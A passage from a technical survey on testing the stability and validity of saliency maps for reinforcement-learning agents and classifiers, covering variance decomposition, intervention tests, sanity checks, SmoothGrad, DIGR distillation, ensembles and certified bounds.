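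| Repeat, $e$ | Method noise |

The remaining part, $abc$, covers differences between policies that appear only for particular combinations of frame and method.

Using the same frames for every policy removes $b$ from the comparison. Extra runs reduce only the effect of $e$. Averaging over more frames reduces the policy-and-frame part. If its standard deviation is 0.10, it adds an error of about 0.045 to a policy's average over five independent frames, and about 0.014 over 50. Two methods are too few for a useful estimate of $\sigma^2_c$, so comparing their results directly makes more sense.

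### The ball's share in three policies

Suppose that someone runs a sampling method twice on the same frames for three policies, and averages the ball's share over the frames:

| Policy | First run | Second run | Mean | Variance of the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |

The repeat variance is the average of the last column, 0.0004. The three means have a variance of 0.01, but some of that is method noise, because averaging two runs still leaves half the repeat variance in each mean. The policy variance is therefore 0.01 − 0.0002 = 0.0098. The intraclass correlation is the policy variance as a fraction of the variance among single runs:

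$$\text{ICC} = \frac{0.0098}{0.0098 + 0.0004} = 0.96$$

About 96% of the variance comes from differences between the policies' maps, and 4% from the method's random sampling. The same three means (0.50, 0.30 and 0.40) could also have come from pairs of runs that scored 0.60 and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and 0.50 and 0.30. The repeat variance would then be 0.02. Averaging two runs halves that to 0.01, which is the variance of the three means, so random sampling alone would account for their spread and the intraclass correlation would be zero.

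The intraclass correlation of 0.96 is imprecise because it comes from only three policies. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed values, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to almost 1. The correlation also depends on which policies are in the study. With the same method noise and true shares of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39, it would be only 0.2, because the policies hardly differ. Reporting the repeat variance as well lets readers see that the method is no noisier than before.

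### Errors that repeat perfectly

A high intraclass correlation rules out method noise as the main cause of a difference, but not systematic bias. A plain gradient map has no random sampling, so its repeat variance is zero and its intraclass correlation is 1 whenever the policies' maps differ at all. Two policies that differ only by an offset shared by all logits would therefore have an intraclass correlation of 1, although they always act the same.

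Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, found a bias of this kind in agents that steer a robot arm towards a red target. Their first occlusion maps used a Gaussian blur, and some agents confused the blurred patch with the target, so the maps showed saliency where the only thing of interest was the blur itself. Repeating the calculation would have put the false saliency in the same places. Replacing the blur with pixels from an average of many frames removed some of these artefacts.

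A second method can expose a bias that the first doesn't share. Here are the three policies' average shares again, with two possible results from another method:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Second method, same order | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second method, opposite order | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If the order is the same, the two methods put different amounts of saliency on the ball but show the same differences between policies. If the order is reversed, each policy averages 0.35 over the two methods, so the policy component of the variance is zero and all the disagreement is in the policy-by-method interaction. The first method's intraclass correlation is 0.96 in both cases.

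Two methods can still agree because they share a fault. For example, a gradient map and an occlusion map of the same raw logit would both pick up the logit offset, so their agreement would be weak evidence of a real difference between policies. It's better to choose methods that are likely to fail in different ways, and to apply both to a target output with no shared offset, such as a logit difference.

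### Separating seeds from methods outside games

Two recent studies, one in education and one in language, separated the effect of the training seed from the effect of the method, but neither involved reinforcement learning.

Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), examined networks that predict from students' clicks whether they will pass an online course. The main explanation method, the contrastive explanation method (CEM), looks for a small change to a student's features that would flip the prediction. For each of four courses, Swamy and collaborators trained five networks from different seeds and explained the predictions for the same 100 students. They then ran CEM five times on the most accurate network, using different random numbers each time.

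Changing the network's seed changed the importance scores a lot, even though the five networks were about equally accurate. In one course, the time a student spent watching videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.00 in one network and 0.34 in another. Changing CEM's seed made much less difference, and in two of the courses almost none. But for LIME and SHAP, which the researchers tested on these courses and two smaller ones, the network's seed and the method's own sampling both caused a lot of variation.

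Only one network per course had repeated runs, so the design wasn't fully crossed. The researchers also compared the two standard deviations without removing the method's noise from the variation across networks. That hardly matters for CEM, but it could for LIME. If the standard deviation was 0.10 across networks and 0.08 across runs, and the errors were independent, the standard deviation due to the networks themselves would be $\sqrt{0.10^2 - 0.08^2} = 0.06$.

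CEM's scores come from changes that flip a prediction, so they are closer to an intervention test than a gradient map is. But several small changes might flip the same prediction. If the search always finds the same one for a given network, its results will look stable, and two networks could have different scores even though either network's change would flip the prediction in both. Trying one network's changes on the other would show whether this is happening.

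Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured systematic bias more directly by training language models on random labels, so that no position in the input should have mattered more than another. They trained two pretrained models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each from different seeds to classify sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks. For each of six explanation methods, they kept only the most salient token in each sequence and counted how often it fell in each position.

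Let $P_s$ be the distribution of top positions for seed $s$, and $\text{JS}$ the Jensen–Shannon distance. The first of their scores measures consistency across the $n = 10$ seeds:

$$\text{Bias-cons} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{s<s'} \text{JS}(P_s, P_{s'})$$

The second, Bias-attr, pools the seeds and averages the distance between one method's distribution and those of the other five. The third, Bias-agg, is the distance from the pooled distribution to a uniform one. Agreement across seeds doesn't rule out bias, because a method that always picked the first token would have a Bias-cons of 0 (perfect consistency) and a very high Bias-agg.

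Bias-cons position scores averaged 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, so the seed did affect the results. The choice of method could have a much larger effect. On sequences of commas and full stops, ModernBERT's Bias-agg was 0.66 with plain gradients, 0.16 with integrated gradients and 0.07 with LIME. All three methods were applied to the same ten networks, so differences between seeds can't have caused the gap.

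It's less clear that the plain gradients were wrong. The output of a network that performs no better than chance could still be slightly more sensitive to the first token, and a gradient map would be correct to show this. Kamp and colleagues recognise that Bias-agg mixes the model's bias with the method's. They found that in all six combinations of model and data set, the method furthest from the others on position was also the furthest from uniform. That is a reason to suspect the outlying method, but it doesn't prove that the majority is right.

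The pattern also changed with the task. When the models learned to detect statements about causes, which both did almost perfectly, integrated gradients had the most position bias for BERT on positive examples, and a version of SHAP had the most for ModernBERT. A saliency method's bias in Pong may therefore differ from its bias in Breakout.

### Similar outputs and similar reasoning

When a map changes after a small change to the frame, the policy is the same but the question is much the same too. Either the method is unstable or the network now relies on something else. Kiourti and colleagues try to separate these possibilities in image classifiers by comparing maps only for inputs that the network treats as similar. An altered image $x'$ qualifies if

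$$|F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - x'\|_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the class that the network predicts for the original image. They also train the procedure that generates the altered images to keep the same predicted class. Their score, output-similarity robustness, is the average distance between the maps, so a lower value means a more stable method:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{x'} \|E(x) - E(x')\|_2$$

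Finding suitable images requires training a small generative network for each original image, which takes about 46 seconds for a small colour photograph. The result also depends on the classifier's logits, so comparing five agents on 50 frames would require training 250 networks, which would take more than three hours even at that speed.

Kiourti and colleagues' main experiment used two classifiers for each of three data sets, one well trained and one barely trained. On small colour photographs, the classifiers were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. Their score, output-similarity robustness, ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both classifiers. An older sensitivity score ranked them differently, placing integrated gradients last for the accurate classifier and fourth for the inaccurate one. They conclude that their score measures a method's stability independently of how well the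 network has learned.

A stable ranking is encouraging, but a method could rank well for every network simply because it produces small values. The score as defined has no normalisation, so multiplying every value in a map by 0.1 would make the method look ten times as stable.

SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity is the correlation between the total saliency of a set of pixels and the drop in the logit when those pixels are replaced. Integrated gradients was less stable than SmoothGrad but more faithful. Kiourti and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between stability and fidelity.

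A network can compute the same logits in different ways. Suppose a Pong agent's logit for "up" is the larger of two numbers, one based on the ball and the other on the opponent's paddle. If the numbers are 2.0 and 0.5 on one frame and 0.5 and 2.0 on another, the logit is 2.0 both times, but the agent relies on the ball in the first frame and on the paddle in the second. A good saliency map should differ between the two frames, but output-similarity robustness would penalize the method for that difference if the frames were close enough to qualify as similar. Hiding the ball would reveal what the agent relies on, because the logit would fall to 0.5 on the first frame and stay at 2.0 on the second.

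The condition on the output is also quite loose. It restricts the logit of only one action, and the experiments allowed that logit to change by as much as 5. With two actions, losing a lead of 5 lowers the preferred action's probability from about 0.993 to 0.5. For agents, it would be safer to require every action's probability to be similar in both frames, and then to intervene on the highlighted objects in each frame before attributing a change in the map to the method.

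### Intervention tests on Atari agents

Researchers used to draw conclusions from agents' saliency maps with little of this kind of testing. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further evidence, and one of these relied on more saliency maps.

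Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims based on saliency maps in a form that an experiment could refute, by specifying the salient object, the representation the agent is thought to have learned, and the behaviour that representation leads to. They then change the state of the game using ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which the experimenter can position every object. The game draws the new screen, so the agent receives an image that follows the game's rules. A blurred patch never appears in normal play, so the network's output for it may not mean much.

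Some interventions change more than the factor they are meant to test. For example, moving the player to test its reaction to one enemy also changes its distance from all the others. Atrey and colleagues call these "fat-hand" interventions, a term from the literature on causal models.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) tested three hypotheses about agents trained with A2C. One test shifted the wall of bricks in Breakout sideways to see whether the saliency around a tunnel would follow the tunnel. The saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show that the map was wrong, because an agent could easily have learned to respond to a tunnel in only one part of the screen.

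The other two tests used Amidar, a game in which the player covers a maze of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, so the agent might have been using the score to track its position along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, keeping it fixed, and making it count down from 3,000. Each change affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early.

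This supports the map in one respect, since the agent did depend on the score display. But the amount of saliency was a poor guide to the amount of harm. Saliency on the score followed almost the same course under every intervention, and its changes correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27, with only one correlation statistically significant). After an agent died, the team recorded its saliency as zero and carried its last reward forward, which should have strengthened the correlations, if anything.

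Atrey and colleagues first tested the third hypothesis, that enemies are more salient when they are close, on 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They report no correlation between distance and saliency, but their figures include a correlation of −0.275 for the fourth enemy, which is far too strong to be chance in that many frames. When they moved that enemy closer and further away, the correlation was −0.028. The reported p-values imply roughly 130 measurements per enemy in this test, so if distance had caused the first correlation, it would probably have shown up again. Something else that varied with distance during play seems to have caused it.

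These experiments tested explanations of individual agents and didn't compare seeds, but the same interventions would work for several policies at once. For example, moving the ball ten pixels might change the chosen action on 60%, 35% and 45% of the shared frames for the three policies with ball shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40. The responses would then be in the same order as the shares, which is good evidence of a real difference, although with three policies this would happen by chance one time in six. If all three changed their action on 45% of frames and their probabilities shifted equally, the differences in ball share would not correspond to a difference in how the policies respond to that movement.

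### A distractor and a robot arm

Dai and colleagues compared several kinds of agent on both saliency and performance. Each agent controlled one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco. Half of the agents had trained with domain randomisation, in which the simulator kept changing the colours and textures of everything except the target. Some also received proprioceptive inputs (the positions and speeds of the arm's joints). The team used five seeds for each combination. They then placed a red cube near the red ball that the arm had to reach.

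| Agents | Saliency on the cube | Success without the cube | Success with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, randomised, no joint inputs | None visible | 0.983 | 0.913 |
| Fetch, randomised, joint inputs | Visible | 0.997 | 0.963 |
| Jaco, not randomised, no joint inputs | Large | 0.995 | 0.274 |
| Jaco, not randomised, joint inputs | Minimal | 0.995 | 0.258 |

Saliency on the cube did not correspond to how much the cube reduced performance. In the Fetch pair, the agents with visible saliency on the cube lost less performance. In the Jaco pair, both kinds of agent lost more than 70 percentage points, although only one kind had much saliency on the cube.

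The comparison is flawed because the maps came from the best seed of each kind, while the success rates are averages over all the seeds. The Fetch result is weak for that reason and because the two drops differ by only about 0.04, which is within the combined uncertainty of the success rates. The Jaco result is stronger, because the two agents still did almost equally badly in a separate test that used only the best seed of each kind. In that test, Dai and colleagues put the cube in nine different places, and the agents succeeded 18% and 20% of the time.

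The agents' recurrent memory may explain part of the mismatch, because an occlusion map of the current frame leaves it out. An agent that had already selected the cube might keep moving towards it even if the cube disappeared from the latest frame. A region can also be salient because occluding it has a harmless effect, such as slightly changing the arm's speed.

A Jaco agent without joint inputs has to find its own arm by sight, but in the randomised version of this agent the saliency around the arm was faint enough to miss easily. In another intervention, Dai and colleagues made the arm invisible, which cut these agents' success rate from 0.650 to 0.007. For randomised Jaco agents with joint inputs, the rate fell only from 0.991 to 0.916. The researchers caution that some of the damage could come from the unfamiliar sight of a scene without an arm, but the contrast between the two kinds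 of agent is still very large.

### Maps that ignore the weights

An explanation method can't reveal differences between policies if its maps don't depend on the trained weights. It would give the same map for every seed, and someone could mistake this for agreement between the policies.

Adebayo and colleagues check for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after. A linear network's gradient map consists of its weights, so new weights produce a new map. A method fails the check if its maps stay much the same.

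The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that fail. It changes the usual backward pass by discarding negative signals at each ReLU unit. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't change the backward pass did respond to random weights.

The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested image classifiers on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, because the trained network's map highlighted the object that mattered and a random network's map did not. If a picture contains a single object on a blank background, almost any map will highlight it, whatever the weights. So for agents, it makes sense to run the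 check on frames with several objects, only some of which affect the reward.

A saliency method that can tell a trained network from a random one could still miss differences between training seeds, because two trained networks usually differ much less than a trained network and a random one do.

### An order for the tests

The researcher should choose the frames, target output, interventions and tolerance before starting, and use the same method settings for every policy. The quickest tests come first because a failure there can make the later ones unnecessary.

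| Step | Result | Conclusion that it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomise the weights | The maps hardly change | This method can't show whether the policies differ |
| | The maps change clearly | The maps depend on the weights, so the comparison can go on |
| 2. Repeat the method on the shared frames | The runs differ about as much as the policies do | Nothing yet about the policies; the method needs more samples |
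| | The runs differ much less than the policies do | Method noise doesn't explain the difference, but bias might |
| 3. Use a second method with different weaknesses | The order of the policies changes | The difference depends on the method |
| | The order stays the same | A real difference is more likely, unless both methods share a bias |
| 4. Change the highlighted feature in the game | The policies respond differently, as the maps imply | The difference is real for these frames and interventions |
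| | The policies respond alike | These interventions give no evidence of a real difference |
| | The policies respond differently although their maps agree | The maps missed a real difference |

Policies that respond alike in the fourth step could still differ under an untested intervention. The taxi policies of Gross and colleagues, for example, behaved identically until their task became longer. It may be worth testing the policies under changes they are likely to encounter in use before attributing differences between their maps to a fault in the method.

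The fourth step doesn't require a saliency map. A researcher who already suspects that one agent relies on the score display can change the score straight away, even if the maps failed an earlier test. Maps are more useful when there are too many objects to test and the researcher has to choose which to test first.

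## Methods that make saliency maps more stable, and their cost

Saliency maps that highlighted the centre of the screen on every frame would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the agent. Plain gradient maps can come close to this by accident. In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to drive in the CARLA simulator. Over a sequence of frames, the agent's plain gradient maps highlighted only the central region, regardless of the traffic.

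Researchers have tried to stabilise saliency maps by averaging over noisy copies of the frame, by training the network differently, and by averaging over training seeds. Each method can push a map towards a constant one, which is useless, and some methods also produce maps that explain a different policy from the original.

### Averaging over noisy frames

SmoothGrad computes a gradient map for each of $n$ noisy copies of the input and averages them:

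$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) developed SmoothGrad for image classifiers. When they moved in tiny steps from a photograph to a noisy copy that looked identical, the derivatives with respect to one pixel changed sharply, although the classifier's answer stayed correct. They argue that the average gradient over nearby images is more meaningful than the gradient at any single image.

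Averaging makes the gradient map of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ change gradually, whereas the map from a single input reverses as soon as the other variable becomes larger. Each noisy copy has a gradient of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the average score of $x_1$ is the fraction of copies in which $x_1$ is larger. With many copies, this fraction approaches $\Phi\bigl((x_1-x_2)/(\sigma\sqrt2)\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

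| Noise $\sigma$ | Map at (0.51, 0.50) | Map at (0.50, 0.51) | Map at (0.80, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.64, 0.36 | 0.36, 0.64 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.42 |

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the abrupt switch becomes gradual, and the map still highlights $x_1$ where it is clearly the larger input. At $\sigma = 1$ the map is nearly the same everywhere. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, but they chose these levels by eye and found that the best level depends on the image.

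*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* also reports little visible improvement beyond 50 samples. In the max example with $\sigma = 0.1$, 50 samples leave a standard error of 0.07 on each score, more than the 0.06 difference between the two neighbouring points. SmoothGrad therefore replaces some input sensitivity with noise from its own random sampling. Using the same 50 noise patterns for both frames would cancel much of this noise.

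Averaging the gradients gives the same result, in the limit of many samples, as taking the gradient of the average output:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\bigr] = \nabla\,\mathbb E\bigl[f(x+\epsilon)\bigr]$$

SmoothGrad thus explains a smoothed version of the policy, whose outputs can differ from the original's. At (0.51, 0.50) with $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed function is 0.56 and the original is 0.51. If the average logits over the noisy frames favour another action, the map explains a decision that the agent didn't make. Checking for this takes little extra computation because the network has already processed those frames. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* cites a conclusion by Seo and colleagues that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. This is true in the sense that SmoothGrad leaves the original network's gradient unchanged.

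The SmoothGrad equation also averages the gradients with their signs, so any absolute value must be taken afterward. For $|x_1-x_2|$ at a point where the inputs are equal, the signed gradients cancel to zero but their absolute values average to 1, so two SmoothGrad implementations could produce completely different values for the same pixel.

Smilkov and colleagues compared maps only by eye. Later measurements suggest that the smoothing has drawbacks, such as the low fidelity that Kiourti and colleagues found on classifiers. Xing and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to guided backpropagation maps for an agent in a simple grid game. The total saliency on the objects that mattered hardly changed (82.8 before and 83.1 after), while the saliency on empty floor rose from 36 to 85.

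*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad, but NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights rather than to the input. FusionGrad does both. A NoiseGrad map averages over networks near the original in weight space. This is a much narrower range than an average over training seeds would cover, because networks trained from different seeds can end up far apart.

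### Penalising the network's gradients

Instead of smoothing the map afterwards, one can train the network to have smaller gradients. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, did this with image classifiers by minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\mathcal L\bigl(f_\theta(x^{(i)}),y^{(i)}\bigr)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_x \mathcal L\bigl(f_\theta(x^{(i)}),y^{(i)}\bigr)\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

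Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual loss for input $x^{(i)}$ with label $y^{(i)}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training has to differentiate the gradient itself, so the method is called double backpropagation.

A penalty like this might make maps from different training seeds agree more. In the jump-or-wait example, the three policies that act alike during play have gradient maps of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Their squared lengths are 4, 4 and 2, so the penalty is smallest for the third policy, which uses both pixels equally, whatever the training seed. None of the classifier studies here tested this on agents, and any gain in agreement would come from replacing the original policy with a different one.

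However, small gradients don't guarantee a stable pattern. The function $0.01\max(x_1,x_2)$ has a gradient 100 times smaller than that of $\max(x_1,x_2)$, but its map still switches from one input to the other where $x_1=x_2$, and the two maps are identical after normalisation. Too strong a penalty can also make the network useless, since a network can reduce its gradient to zero by ignoring its input. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 digit classifiers with penalty weights $\lambda$ from 10 to 180,000, and stopped there because the models began to degenerate.

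Their main measurement was alignment, which is high when the saliency map resembles the image:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x,\nabla \Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla \Psi(x)\|}$$

$\Psi$ is the score of the predicted class. Networks that were harder to fool tended to have higher alignment, although alignment levelled off on digits. For a linear two-class network without a bias term, alignment equals the distance an image must move before its class changes. But a map that copied the frame would have the highest possible alignment for every policy. Better alignment may therefore make a map easier to read without showing more accurately what the agent uses.

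### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for the small alteration of each input that increases the loss most, then trains on the altered input. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is small, the worst loss is approximately

$$\mathcal L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal L(x)\|_1$$

The last term adds up the absolute derivatives. Penalizing this sum tends to push many of the derivatives to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this effect to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse, clean-looking maps. Unlike the squared penalty, this penalty is the same for all three jump-or-wait policies, because the absolute derivatives sum to 2 in each.

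Sparse maps can still be unstable. The map of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has only one nonzero score, but that score moves to the other input when a perturbation changes which input is larger. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, tested this on digit classifiers. They attacked the saliency maps of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and measured how many of the most salient 25% of pixels remained in that group. The overlap was 57.3% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for the adversarially trained one, even though the adversarially trained network had good-looking maps. Unrelated maps would overlap by 25%.

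Adversarial training trains a network to keep its label under attack, but an attack on the saliency map changes the map without changing the label. When Levine and colleagues trained a network against attacks on the map itself, the overlap between the original and attacked maps rose above 80%. Etmann and colleagues note that adversarial training, like every known defence, lowers accuracy. Both kinds of training produce a new network, and its map can't be used to explain the original network.

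### DIGR

Xing and colleagues designed Distillation with selective Input Gradient Regularization, or DIGR, for reinforcement learning agents. It starts with a trained teacher policy $\pi_t$ and trains a new student policy $\pi_\theta$, from random weights, to copy its action probabilities. At the same time, it penalises the student's gradient saliency wherever blurring the frame hardly affected the teacher:

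$$L = \mathbb E_{s\sim D}\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\bigl[M^{t}_{p,i}\le\lambda\bigr]\,M^{\theta}_{g,i}\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[D_{KL}(\pi_t(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\bigr]$$

$M^t_p$ is the teacher's blur occlusion map and $M^\theta_g$ is the student's gradient map. Each is scaled to a maximum of 1 so that the student can't avoid the penalty just by shrinking all its gradients. The team set the threshold $\lambda$ to 0.1, and $\alpha$ weights the copying term. $D$ is a set of stored frames with the teacher's maps already computed.

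DIGR was meant to make saliency maps faster to produce. In CARLA, a blur occlusion map took 0.97 seconds and a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds. A new frame arrived every 0.05 seconds, so an occlusion map was about 19 frames out of date by the time it was ready. A DIGR student needs only the gradient map, because the slow calculation happens during training.

Xing and colleagues measured map quality in a MiniGrid game in which a red agent must fetch a green object and leave a blue and a yellow one alone. They summed the saliency over 10,000 states, separately for the agent and target and for the empty tiles. The AUC in the table is the chance that a pixel of the agent or target gets more saliency than a pixel of an empty tile.

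| Map | On agent and target | On empty tiles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, gradient | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Teacher, guided backpropagation | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Teacher, blur occlusion | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Teacher, SARFA | 58.4 | 42.2 | 0.895 |
| DIGR student, gradient | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

The improvement over the teacher's gradient map is very large. But the test left out the walls and the two distracting objects, so a map that highlighted everything except the empty floor would get a perfect AUC for any policy. Guided backpropagation did nearly as well as DIGR, even though its maps can change little when the network's weights are randomised. The example maps are better evidence, because the student's saliency falls on the agent and target rather than the distractors. In Breakout the student's maps mostly highlight the paddle and ball, and in CARLA they highlight nearby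 vehicles.

DIGR's loss resembles the one that Heo and colleagues used in an attack to falsify classifiers' saliency maps. Both combine a penalty on saliency with a term that preserves performance, but DIGR takes its target from the teacher's own occlusion map. A student could still satisfy the penalty by becoming insensitive to small changes in a pixel around each training frame while remaining sensitive to larger ones. Comparing the student's gradient map with its own occlusion map would be a good way to check for this.

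The gradient map in the loss can also miss pixels that affect the agent's action. It scores each pixel $s_i$ by $\bigl|\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\partial\pi(a|s)/\partial s_i\bigr|$. Suppose that "left" and "right" each have a probability of 0.45 and "stay" has 0.10. If brightening a pixel moves probability from left to right, the terms for those two actions cancel and the pixel gets a score of zero, even though it could change which way the agent moves.

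The loss in return appears to be small. The teacher succeeded every time in MiniGrid and averaged 320 points in Breakout. Xing and colleagues describe the student's performance as similar, but they show only training curves and don't report the size of the gap. The students also kept more of their reward than the teachers under four kinds of attack on their actions. Copying alone helped slightly, and the gradient penalty accounted for most of the improvement. DIGR makes gradient maps cleaner, but its effect on their stability is still unknown because the team didn't measure whether the maps changed less under attack or whether students trained from different seeds had similar maps.

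Beylier and colleagues later cited DIGR on how slow perturbation maps are. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), which distils agents into interpretable policies, also cites it. In *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026) distilled a braking policy that works from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead, not from images. They used SHAP to explain both policies' braking, and how similar the explanations were depended on the simulated town. In one town, much of the similarity came from a hand-written safety rule that overrode the student in risky situations. A close match between a teacher's and a student's explanations may therefore have little to do with what the student learned.

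### Averaging over training seeds

Suppose ten Pong agents play equally well. Five have 80% of their saliency on the ball and none on the opponent's paddle, and the other five have the reverse. The average map puts 40% on each object, which matches none of the agents. A reader of that map would expect hiding the ball to do moderate harm to any of them, but it might ruin the play of five and leave the other five unaffected.

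Averaging over agents would still make the result look stable. If the two types of agent are equally common, the ball's share has a standard deviation of 0.4 among individual agents, but only about 0.13 among averages of ten agents and 0.04 among averages of 100. Publishing each agent's share next to the average would reveal the two types.

The average of the members' gradient maps describes the ensemble if the ensemble acts on its members' average logits. In the jump-or-wait example, averaging the logits $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ gives $x_1+x_2$, whose gradient map (1, 1) is the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2). An ensemble that takes a majority vote computes a different function, which the average map may not describe.

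*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) measured the effect of averaging on classifiers. It first proved that two networks can give the same label to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients everywhere except close to the boundary between the labels. This is possible because the label depends only on the sign of the score. One can take almost any unrelated function and add a constant in each region to make it positive where the label should be positive and negative elsewhere. The constants don't change the function's gradients within each region.

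They then trained 500 networks from different seeds on each of five tabular data sets, and 200 on each of two image sets. On German credit applications, two networks shared on average 27% of their five most salient features for the same applicant. Two different applicants in the same network shared 20%, so changing the network altered these features almost as much as changing the applicant. On census data, the figures were 83% and 46%. Averaging the maps within ensembles roughly doubled agreement on the main measures, and larger ensembles agreed more.

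A selective ensemble can also abstain. It counts its members' votes, tests whether the leading label's margin over the runner-up could be due to chance, and abstains if the p-value is above 0.05. With ten members and two labels, at least nine members have to agree for the ensemble to make a prediction. With five members, even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625, so ensembles of five never contradicted one another only because they always abstained.

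Ensembles of 20 never contradicted one another either. They abstained on only 1.4% to 3.6% of inputs in six of the data sets, but on 16.5% in the German credit data. If abstentions count as errors, accuracy on the German credit data was 66.4%, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The mathematical guarantee covers only the labels and does not limit how much the saliency maps can differ.

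An Atari agent can't abstain because it has to act on every frame, but a researcher could withhold the average saliency map on frames where agents trained from different seeds choose different actions. This would require training perhaps 20 agents, and the map would still describe the ensemble rather than the one agent that someone plans to use.

### Certified bounds on the map

A certificate for a saliency map is a proof that no input change below a stated size can alter the map by more than a stated amount. Levine and colleagues derived one for the overlap between the top $K$ pixels before and after a change. Take any map with scores between 0 and 1, average it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\bar h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th highest average score. If the change has a total length of at most $\rho$, then at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay there whenever

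$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\bar h_{[i]}\bigr)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ \ge\ \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

For example, let $\rho = 0.03$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $K = 10$, and suppose that the eighth-highest score is 0.90. The left-hand side is then 0.75, so no pixel with a score of 0.75 or less can overtake any of the top eight. For fewer than eight of the original ten to stay in the top ten, at least three new pixels would have to enter it. At least one of these would have started in 13th place or lower and overtaken one of the top eight. If the 12th-highest score is at most 0.75, this can't happen, and at least eight of the original ten stay.

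In practice the averages come from a limited number of samples, which weakens the certificate. With the 50 samples that Smilkov and colleagues suggest, a 224 × 224-pixel photograph needs a gap of at least 0.79 between the two scores. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 samples, and ordinary SmoothGrad still had no useful guarantee. They therefore changed each map before averaging, setting the most salient values (the top 10%, for example) to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's average score is then the fraction of noisy copies in which it reaches the top 10%. This produced useful guarantees, but each individual map loses the differences in strength among its top pixels.

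The guarantees cover only very small changes. Levine and colleagues illustrated them on photographs with a limit of $\rho = 0.03$, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Changing one colour value in one pixel by 8 levels out of 255 exceeds this limit. In attacks on a classifier of small photographs, a relaxed form of their method was more stable than SmoothGrad, but about as stable as a SmoothGrad variant that averages squared gradients and has no useful guarantee.

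The certificate does not show that the network uses the certified pixels, because the formula applies to any map. If a program always gives the same ten pixels a score of 1 and all others 0, the formula certifies all ten regardless of which pixels the network uses. The certificate also covers the smoothed map, not the original gradient map. It can't replace an intervention test or a check with randomised weights, so it needs to be used with one of them.

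### Soft stability

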